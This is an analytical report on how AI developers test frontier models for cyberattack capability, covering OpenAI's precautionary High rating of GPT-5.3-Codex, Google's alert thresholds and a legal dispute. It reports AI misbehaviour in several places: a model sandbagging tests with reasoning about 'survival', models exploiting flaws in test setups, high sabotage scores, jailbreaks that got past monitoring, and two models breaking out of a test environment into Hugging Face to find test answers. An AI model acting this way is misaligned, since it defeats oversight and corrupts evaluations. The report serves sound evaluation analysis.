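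Consistency matters more when failure has consequences. Suppose that each attempt to enter a company's network has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out permanently. The attacker's chance of getting in can't exceed 25%, however many attempts they are willing to make. Consistency also makes it easier to attack many targets, because nobody has to supervise the model and clean up after its failures. OpenAI gives both reasons for treating consistency as a separate skill.

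OpenAI's scoring of its cyber ranges, which imitate live networks, looks generous. A model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, but an attacker on a live network might not get 16 chances. The rule is easier to defend as an early warning, since it is better to notice a dangerous ability while it is still unreliable. The resulting pass rate is not the share of attacks that would succeed.

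### Budget and harness

Evaluators also have to decide how long the model may work, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack gets the same score as one that could not start it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised the token budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million. According to OpenAI, this improved results by as much as 59%, and they were still improving at the highest budget.

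McFadyen and her colleagues at AISI found much the same with CTFs. They tested ten models on 71 challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. On *The Last Ones*, a range with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had stopped improving, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newest had levelled off near the top of the scale. However, they counted a model as still improving if it gained one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is a fairly low threshold, so some of the remaining gains may be small and require many more tokens.

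Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide progress from one generation to the next. This is a particular problem for a developer that sets a test threshold in advance, because a new model may stay below it for lack of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. Scores at large budgets are a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do, while scores at small budgets show what almost anyone could do.

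Results also depend on the harness. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long attack it may lose track of passwords it has found or routes it has already tried. Some harnesses address this through compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its ranges when the harness used compaction.

A model may not try hard even with a good harness. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. According to the records, the newer model often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Its lower score may be due more to a lack of persistence than to a lack of skill.

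Evaluators disagree about how to score a model's refusals. ExploitGym counts refusals as failures, while Liu and colleagues excluded 12 refused trials from their calculations. OpenAI, discussing its biology tests, says it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusing doesn't make the model look less capable.

These problems support OpenAI's practice of treating test results as a lower bound. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two, it kept producing new exploits well after the two-hour mark and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Counting those longer runs, the models together solved 239 tasks, far more than any single model solved in two hours. An attacker with access to several models could combine them too, but developers assess their models one at a time.

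### Contamination and saturation

Contamination, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. The tasks or their solutions may have been in its training data, or it may be able to look them up during the test. The risk is greatest for public tests. Competitors often publish solutions to CTFs, and the flaws in CVE-Bench come from a public catalogue. A model might therefore recall an answer it could not have worked out, which would be little help against an unpublished flaw.

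Wang, Shi and colleagues checked for this in CyberGym by including 139 more recent flaws, and found no strong effect. That is reassuring about the models they tested in 2025, but later models may have been trained on the newer flaws too. ExploitGym is less exposed to this problem because many of its tasks have no complete solutions in existence. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can recite details of a task before it starts to solve it. However, outsiders can't inspect private tasks for errors.

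A test is saturated when models score so highly that their results no longer show which is more capable. In the original CVE-Bench experiments in March 2025, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws, even with a description and five attempts at each one. Eleven months later, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 90% on most of the same tasks without a description. OpenAI has also stopped reporting results for its high-school and college-level CTFs.

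Irregular, a company whose tests OpenAI and Anthropic use, reports in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that some recent models had mostly saturated its tests of individual skills, including the hard ones. No model it had tried had solved its newer scenarios, which require a long chain of steps. Irregular has a commercial interest in demand for new tests, and the article is undated, so later models may have solved these scenarios.

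A low score on an easy test, with a generous budget and a good harness, is fairly strong evidence that a model is far from a threshold. Once models score near 100%, the test no longer provides this evidence, because the developer can't tell from the score how much more the models can do beyond the test.

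## What does it mean to act because a capability cannot be ruled out?

When a model scores too high on a test to show that it is below a capability threshold, its developer can wait for proof that the model is dangerous or strengthen the safeguards without that proof. A developer that doesn't wait makes a precautionary designation, which means it treats the model as above the threshold because the evidence cannot rule that out. OpenAI did this in 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex at its High level, and cited the same uncertainty about its Critical level when it restricted Astra. Google has a similar rule and also keeps a margin for error below its threshold.

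### Why a failure can settle more than a pass

A developer can use a cyber test to rule out the capability to carry out a serious attack if every model with that capability would pass the test. A model that fails then lacks the capability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. Similarly, someone who can't run a mile can't run a marathon, but someone who can run a mile might not be able to run a marathon.

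OpenAI calls a score of this kind a canary threshold. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes excellent results on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. A fairly artificial test, such as a hacking puzzle, can therefore be useful, provided that any model able to carry out a real attack could also solve the puzzle.

That condition is hard to guarantee. OpenAI chose what to test by studying past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and looking for skills they had all required, including consistency. But a model could make up for weaknesses that would have stopped a human team. A model that broke into only one network in a hundred would be very inconsistent, but a criminal group could run it against ten thousand networks. A test can also cover the wrong part of a broad skill. For example, a model could do badly on CVE-Bench's web applications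 and still be excellent at finding flaws in operating systems.

The inference also requires good elicitation, because a failure shows inability only if the testers got the model's best performance. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model sometimes stopped before solving a challenge, often by giving up or asking for hints against instructions, and Irregular made it continue. Testers who let it stop would have recorded some of those attempts as failures.

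A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on knowledge questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The tasks did not involve hacking, and Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour overall. Still, a model that reasons this way has something to gain from failing, which is a problem for any rule that relaxes safeguards after a failed test. Newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety documents for Google's latest model, the blogger thezvi reports that the model's awareness of tests is much higher, though he finds it unclear how much this affects the results.

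### How many failures are enough?

Even with a good test and strong elicitation, a model that sometimes succeeds can fail many times in a row. A model with success rate r fails n independent attempts with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this probability equal to 5% gives the highest success rate still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

OpenAI uses 16 attempts for each scenario in its cyber ranges. A model that fails all 16 could still have a success rate as high as 17%, or about one in six.

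| Attempts, all of which fail | Highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance that the same number of attempts would reveal a model with a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 16 | 17% | 56% |
| 50 | 6% | 92% |
| 200 | 1.5% | Over 99% |

If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, an attacker who made 50 attempts unnoticed would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that tested the same model only 16 times would see no successes 44% of the time. To rule out a success rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

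More attempts reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. If the test harness lacks a tool that the model needs, 300 failures show that the model can't do the task without that tool, which an attacker might supply.

### When is precaution worth the cost?

No test can bring the probability of a capability down to zero, so a developer has to decide how low is low enough. A simple rule is to apply safeguards when p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the model has the capability, H is the harm the safeguards would avert if it does, and C is the cost of the safeguards. This is the same as applying them when p is greater than C/H. When p is below that ratio, the developer has ruled the capability out for practical purposes.

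The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the safeguards cost 5% as much as the harm they would avert, so the developer should apply them if p, the probability that the model has the capability, is above 5%. Before testing, the developer puts p at 20%. On its test, 95% of models with the capability pass, but so do 40% of models without it.

Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be capable, and 190 of those would pass the test while 10 would fail. Of the 800 incapable models, 320 would pass and 480 would fail. A model that passes therefore has a 37% chance of being capable (190 of 510), and a model that fails has a 2% chance (10 of 490), so the developer should apply the safeguards after a pass but not after a failure.

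A developer that assumes a passing model has the capability will probably be wrong, since 63% of models that pass lack it. Precaution is still the better choice because the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. The developer should also have applied them before the test, when the probability that the model had the capability was 20%. Since a pass doesn't change that decision, the test is useful in practice only when a model fails and can then go without the safeguards.

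Small changes to the assumptions can remove that value.

| Assumption | Chance of capability after a pass | After a failure | Does a failure clear the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 37% | 2% | Yes |
| Weak elicitation, so only 80% of capable models pass | 33% | 8% | No |
| A 50% chance of capability before testing | 70% | 8% | No |
| A saturated test, which 95% of incapable models also pass | 20% | 20% | No |

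The 50% case is likely to become more common. As models improve in general, developers should expect each new model to be more capable even before they run any cyber tests, so the same failure on a test should reassure them less.

When a developer uses several tests, it is better to weigh the results together than to clear a model for failing one. A single failure would rule out the capability if capable models always passed every test, but they can fail by chance, and each extra test gives them another opportunity to do so. Suppose the developer in the original example uses three tests like the one above, and the results are independent among capable models and among incapable ones. A model that passes two and fails one still has an 11% chance of being capable. That is more than twice the level at which the developer should act, yet a rule requiring three passes would clear the model. The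 Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions on cumulative evidence.

Nobody knows H or C with much precision either. H includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, so it is small if attackers can easily get around them. It also depends on what else attackers can use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. C includes lost sales and the flaws that defenders miss because they can't use the model freely. A developer bears the lost sales itself, but most of the harm from an attack falls on other people, so the developer will probably act too rarely if it weighs only its own losses.

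The rule applies to each safeguard separately. Extra monitoring may be worthwhile when p is only 1%, but halting development requires a higher probability because it costs far more. A developer whose only options are normal release and full restriction will have to choose between doing too little and doing too much.

### Google's margin below the threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tries to act before a model comes close to one of its main capability thresholds, which Google's framework calls Critical Capability Levels. The framework sets an alert threshold below each one, which is meant to give enough warning that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can test more often or move the alert threshold if models improve too quickly for this "safety buffer" to remain adequate.

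When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which will usually include safeguards. A model at the critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risk is acceptable. But Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models get that far, as part of its normal development process.

If the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), Google gives it a separate label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and applies safeguards accordingly, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The decision includes a safety margin for the limits of Google's tests and of its understanding of the threats.

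Google did not give Gemini 3 Pro that label for cyber. It tested the model on 12 hard challenges, each requiring a particular skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. The model used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted both as successes because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. This result put the model above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

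This conclusion is less secure than it looks because Google defines its critical level in terms of uplift with high-impact attacks, and a model can provide a great deal of uplift without completing a whole attack. A criminal group could do the planning itself and use Gemini 3 Pro for the individual steps. In its analysis, Google treats even partial automation of the necessary skills as a way to make attacks cheaper. Failing the newer challenges is good evidence that the model couldn't carry out such attacks alone, but a model doesn't have to do that to reach the critical level.

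Security experts reviewed Google's results, and outside testers also found that the model struggled with hard tasks. But much of the published argument depends on the 13 challenges, which are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection of real attacks and Google tested each one perfectly, a score of zero would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that could complete one attack in five.

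Google reached similar verdicts on other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to reach the cyber alert threshold, but Google decided it had not reached the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks companies' documents, reports the same result for Gemini 3 Pro's successor.

The verdict changed in October 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by thezvi, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for cyber, where "unmitigated" means without safeguards. Google reported a significant step up in capability over its earlier models and added safeguards in response.

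The word "approaching" makes this a weaker statement than the label in the 2025 report. A model can approach a threshold while still well below it, and Gemini 3 Pro was arguably already approaching this one when it solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. The summary shows that Google is more worried than before, but not how likely Google thinks it is that Argon has reached the level.

Google's framework also allows the company to respond to an alert by raising the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the alert came too early, for example because the tests were easier than Google had thought. But a company under pressure to release a model could use the same provision to dismiss an inconvenient warning, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework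 v3.1*, a critique of the current version, welcomes several of its changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

### Objections to precaution

Precaution can burden defenders for no benefit, since many of the models it restricts will turn out not to have the dangerous capability. The loss is somewhat limited, because a model that can't find serious flaws is also less useful to people who want to fix them. But safeguards can block routine security work that a much weaker model could do.

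Developers can reduce this burden by restricting some users more than others. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google first gave trusted defenders a version of Argon without its cyber safeguards, while the general public had to wait for a version with them. Google says the security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw, so outsiders can't check how much this early access achieved.

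If vetted access reduces the burden of precaution, precaution becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of capability. In the invented example, safeguards whose burden is only 1% of the harm they would avert would be justified even after a failed test, when the chance of capability is 2%. The least burdensome measures therefore shouldn't depend on crossing a threshold. Developers should still count the part of the burden that falls on smaller organisations that can't pass the vetting.

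Applying the label to many models on suspicion also makes it less informative. "Cannot rule out" could describe a model with a 6% chance of being capable or one with a 90% chance. The official result for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro was "alert threshold reached, critical level not reached", although Gemini 3 Pro could solve nearly twice as many hard challenges. A customer who saw only the official results would have missed this change.

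A developer can supply the missing information by publishing its results and its reasons, or even its own estimate of p. It should at least use different words for a model that has demonstrated the capability and one that might have it. Google's label makes this distinction in principle. The published details also have to be understandable, and thezvi complains that he often could not tell what the scores in Argon's safety report meant.

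A precautionary claim is also hard to disprove. If nobody ever uses the model for a serious attack, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been capable of one. A threshold fixed in advance at least lets outsiders check whether the developer followed its own rule. They have less to check when the decision rests on an overall judgement of many tests. thezvi thinks relying on overall judgement works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if it does not. He considers the large developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them is willing to commit to anything.

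Some of the suspicion concerns motive, because a warning that a model may be too dangerous to release freely also advertises its capability. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* concedes that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate", though it insists that the threat is real. A safety report can also be promotional in smaller ways. thezvi found that Google had chosen its comparisons so that Argon always did better than an earlier model, most clearly in a test of how much a model flatters users.

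The best evidence that a developer is not acting only for publicity is the money it gives up. Delaying a release or turning away customers loses revenue, and close monitoring uses computation that the developer could have sold. A company that only wanted attention could get it more cheaply. But a limited release can also make a product seem more desirable, so the cost does not prove sincerity. A designation that changes nothing about who can use the model, or how, deserves much less trust. Even a developer that benefits from the publicity may still be right about the danger.

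Developers might also use precaution as a substitute for measurement. A developer that has already applied its safeguards doesn't urgently need to know whether they were necessary, and better tests are expensive. If every developer reasoned this way, they could restrict models for years without learning which ones were dangerous.

Google's record suggests that this isn't inevitable. At first, Google could not rule out that another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached its critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not. In cyber, Google developed its 13 harder challenges because it expected the older ones to become inadequate.

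A developer can also save money by continuing to test. In the invented example, a model that has passed the first test has a 37% chance of being capable. If the developer runs a second, independent test of the same quality, the model has about a 40% chance of failing it. A failure would lower the probability that the model is capable to 4.7%, just low enough to remove the safeguards.

However, the developer saves that money only if the model fails. It therefore has a reason to keep adding tests until the model fails one, or to try less hard to elicit the model's best performance. Either would be harder to hide if the developer chose the tests and elicitation methods in advance and published every result.

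## How was the precautionary rule applied to GPT-5.3-Codex?

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan and test as though each new model could reach its High level for cyber. Scores on its capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main concern was the models' ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible, but that any defended environment would catch such attacks fairly easily. If he was right, the higher scores were weak evidence of whether a model could defeat the "reasonably hardened targets" in the High definition.

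The announcement committed OpenAI to preparing for High models, but OpenAI could still rate a model below that level, and did so eight days later with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the model as the company's strongest yet on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but concludes that it lacked the consistency that High requires. OpenAI argued that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale attacks. It still added some safeguards to the model and the product because of the model's cyber skills.

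OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents it as the company's most capable model for long programming tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out that qualification when he posted that the model "hits 'high'", as Goldman reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026).

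### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI identified three skills from past incidents: discovering advanced exploits that work in real operations, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI paired each skill with a test and set a canary threshold for it.

| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
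|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | pass@12, from 16 attempts | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, 34 flaws in web applications | Average of three attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Automating whole attacks | Cyber range, 15 scenarios | At least one success in 16 trials | 8 passed | 12 passed |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. But the system card's written account of the cyber tests gives no figure for any of these thresholds. The card does give a threshold for a biology test, 36.4%, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Outsiders can therefore compare the biology result with a stated standard, but they have to rely on OpenAI's statement that the model passed the cyber thresholds.

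The capture-the-flag result can't explain why the rating changed, since OpenAI saw no material difference between the two models' peak performance. The Standard CIO, a trade publication, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6%, but the margin by which it passed is unclear without the threshold.

OpenAI's statements give a rough range for the CVE-Bench threshold. In December, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex scored below the threshold for potentially High capability on this test. In February, it wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. If OpenAI kept the same threshold, and the older model's score was also 87% in December, the threshold was above 87% and no higher than 90%.

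The gap between 90% and 87% is only about three successes in 102 attempts (three attempts at each of 34 flaws). OpenAI calls the two performances comparable, and a second run could easily have reversed their order.

A score of 90% may well be too high for OpenAI to rule out High capability. If so, OpenAI couldn't have confidently ruled it out at 87% either, and the precautionary rule should probably have applied to GPT-5.2-Codex in December. OpenAI has to put the mark somewhere, and it says its decision also drew on other evidence. But a margin for error below the mark, like the one Google uses, would have prevented the rating from depending on a few attempts.

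### How much does the cyber range show?

The two models differed most on the cyber range, where OpenAI describes the newer model's result as a clear step up. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that the older model had passed. They had the same result on the other nine.

OpenAI reports no statistical test of this difference, but its table contains enough information for one. An exact paired test ignores the nine scenarios on which the models agree. If the models were equally capable, each of the other six would be equally likely to favour either model. A split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, would then happen by chance 14 times in 64, which gives a p-value of about 0.22.

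The scoring rule makes such accidents likely. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials has a 56% chance of passing a scenario, so if two models both have that success rate, one will pass and the other fail about half the time. OpenAI does not publish the number of successful trials behind each pass, so readers can't tell a model that succeeded once from one that succeeded every time.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of the five scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex gained, and the two GPT-5.2 models then failed them. Compared with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had also rated below High, GPT-5.3-Codex gained three scenarios and lost none (p = 0.25 on the same test).

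The one loss is questionable too. GPT-5.2-Codex had passed that scenario, called Leaked Token, by a route that OpenAI had not intended, and OpenAI closed the route before testing GPT-5.3-Codex. If the older model's pass dates from before the repair, the two models attempted different versions of the task. Without Leaked Token, the newer model has five gains and no losses, and the p-value falls to about 0.06. (OpenAI's commentary credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with solving Leaked Token, but its results table and the December system card both credit GPT-5.2-Codex.)

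GPT-5.3-Codex may still have been better, but a range with 15 scenarios is too small to show a modest improvement clearly. For the p-value to fall below the conventional 0.05, at least six results would have to differ between the two models, all in favour of the same one.

How the model succeeded is more informative than the number of scenarios it passed. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex analysed an unfamiliar program and found a way into the server running it, without the key details that OpenAI had to give earlier models. In another, it had to keep an attack going over an unstable connection, and OpenAI says it was the first model that could do this reliably.

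GPT-5.3-Codex also reached its goal in two of the scenarios by exploiting mistakes in how OpenAI had set them up. After OpenAI corrected the mistakes, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. The corrected test better measures the intended skill, but it may understate what the model could do to a real company, whose network will contain mistakes of its own.

Besides Leaked Token, the model failed two other scenarios. In one it had to take over parts of the network that other machines rely on, and in the other it had to avoid automatic defences. The second failure matters because OpenAI's definition of High capability includes automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A model that can't avoid a simulated defence system might struggle against an alert security team.

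A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, and some evidence of this came from outside the benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in real software. CAISI saw the model still producing new findings after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. Finding bugs in real software is closer to what a skilled attacker does than solving a prepared puzzle is. However, OpenAI does not say how many bugs CAISI found or how serious they were.

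### Irregular's tests

Irregular tried a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex on three kinds of challenge. The results give little sign of progress over the GPT-5.2 models.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.2-Codex, December | GPT-5.2-Codex, rerun | GPT-5.2 Thinking, rerun | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 79% | 68% | 100% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 80% | 72% |
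| Evading detection | 49% | 52% | 53% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not rated High in cyber, outperformed GPT-5.3-Codex in two categories and matched it in the third. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outperformed GPT-5.2-Codex only on simulated network attacks.

The comparison has a serious weakness because Irregular ran the models in different harnesses. It ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding tool, with web search, and restarted it when it gave up. It reran the older models in its own harness. The results for GPT-5.2-Codex show how much the test conditions can matter. Its score on network attacks was 11 percentage points lower in the rerun than in December, although the set of tasks may have contributed, since the December tests included only medium and hard challenges. A difference of a few points between GPT-5.3-Codex and an older model could come from the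 test conditions.

Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, choose between possible routes and recover when something goes wrong. The model solved none of the challenges, and neither had GPT-5.2-Codex in December. This is the strongest published evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not automate whole attacks, but OpenAI does not report the number of challenges or attempts, which readers would need to judge how strong the evidence is. The result is also weak evidence about whether the model can discover and exploit flaws, the other route to a High rating.

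In December, Irregular calculated that GPT-5.2-Codex cost an average of $5.90 per success on a vulnerability challenge and $32.80 per success on a network attack. OpenAI published no equivalent figures for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. They would have been particularly relevant to a threshold about removing limits on the scale of attacks, because a model that succeeds as often as its predecessor at a tenth of the cost lets an attacker do ten times as much with the same budget.

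Based on the published evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex could probably do some things that earlier models could not, especially when working on its own over long periods. The results don't show that it had reached the High threshold, but a precautionary designation doesn't require them to show that. The weaker part of OpenAI's case is its claim that the model differed enough from GPT-5.2-Codex to need a different rating.

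### What the designation changed

OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations for suspicious cyber activity and created a programme to give vetted defenders wider access. It also delayed full access through its API, the interface that lets customers build the model into their own software and automate its use. However, ordinary logged-in users had the model's advanced cyber capabilities by default and had to verify their identity only if they often used it for high-risk work.

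According to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*, the monitors redirected high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which the company describes as less capable in cyber. OpenAI's range results support that description, but Irregular's do not. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven of the 11 scenarios for which it has a result, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the same 11. If Irregular's results are more accurate, a user whose request was redirected may have lost very little capability.

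Testers also found ways around the monitoring. The UK's AISI spent about ten hours developing a single jailbreak. With 200 attempts per request, it worked at least once on 78% of the prohibited cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Other testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that would work on every example they received, and found six. OpenAI decided that these results were no reason to delay the release, because it had other ways to detect abuse and could ban the accounts responsible.

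The monitor also raised many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 89% of the model's high-risk answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were high-risk. The second figure should be higher in ordinary use if most cases are easier to judge, or lower if very few requests are dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms can delay its reviewers in finding real attackers.

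### The Midas Project's complaint

Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required. If the accusation was correct, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, a California law that had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January.

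OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to act independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability, so no required safeguards were missing. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, which it had already acknowledged in the system card, where it promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework.

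The dispute is about how to read a table in the OpenAI framework. One column lists the safeguards required for a model with High cyber capability, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and sets no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the next column, which explains the risks. OpenAI reads that explanation as limiting the requirement to models that also have long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said they did not look ambiguous to him.

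OpenAI's reading makes some sense given what the safeguards are for. A model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to sabotage the company's research or copy itself to outside computers, even if it writes exploits well, so extra safeguards against those dangers would achieve little.

But the framework already lists that argument, "lack of autonomous capability", among the claims that a developer can make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The natural reading is that OpenAI should make the claim in the report and support it with evidence. A lack of autonomy could then satisfy the requirement, but not exempt OpenAI from it.

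The evidence for that claim was also weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line work, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that these were inconclusive, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI therefore treated two uncertain capabilities in opposite ways. It assumed that the model might be High in cyber because the tests couldn't rule that out, but that it fell short on autonomy because the tests hadn't shown otherwise. Under a consistent precautionary rule, OpenAI would have asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, and it is hard to see how it could have with such limited tests.

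The two positions are also hard to reconcile for another reason. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a High-level cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out automation of whole cyber operations at the High level, and that the range results suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy". The definitions don't match perfectly, because the framework's definition of autonomy also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it. Even so, a model that might be able to run a whole attack without help might also have long-range autonomy.

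Apollo Research's tests gave a further reason for caution. When instructed to sabotage another AI model, GPT-5.3-Codex scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do harm. The tasks were short and took place in a simple simulated setting, so they don't show that the model could sabotage OpenAI's research without anyone noticing.

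OpenAI had been monitoring its models' internal use for five months and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misaligned behaviour. But the monitoring happened after the model had acted, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

The Midas Project has the better argument based on the published wording. That does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law, because a court might accept that the text was ambiguous and that the company followed a reasonable reading of it.

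### What has happened since

The later coverage reports no public ruling on the complaint. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in shows that a safeguard OpenAI considered unnecessary in February could become urgent within months, although these models were newer and GPT-5.3-Codex may not have had the same ability.

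By August, OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the inquiry also covered other cyber incidents and risks. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta's office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law.

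Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Press accounts of the claims focus on the July incident and do not mention GPT-5.3-Codex or SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers illegal (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

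## How was the Critical threshold applied in 2026?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the cyber test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical, and the incident raised the question of whether it should already have done so.

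### The Hugging Face incident

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal.

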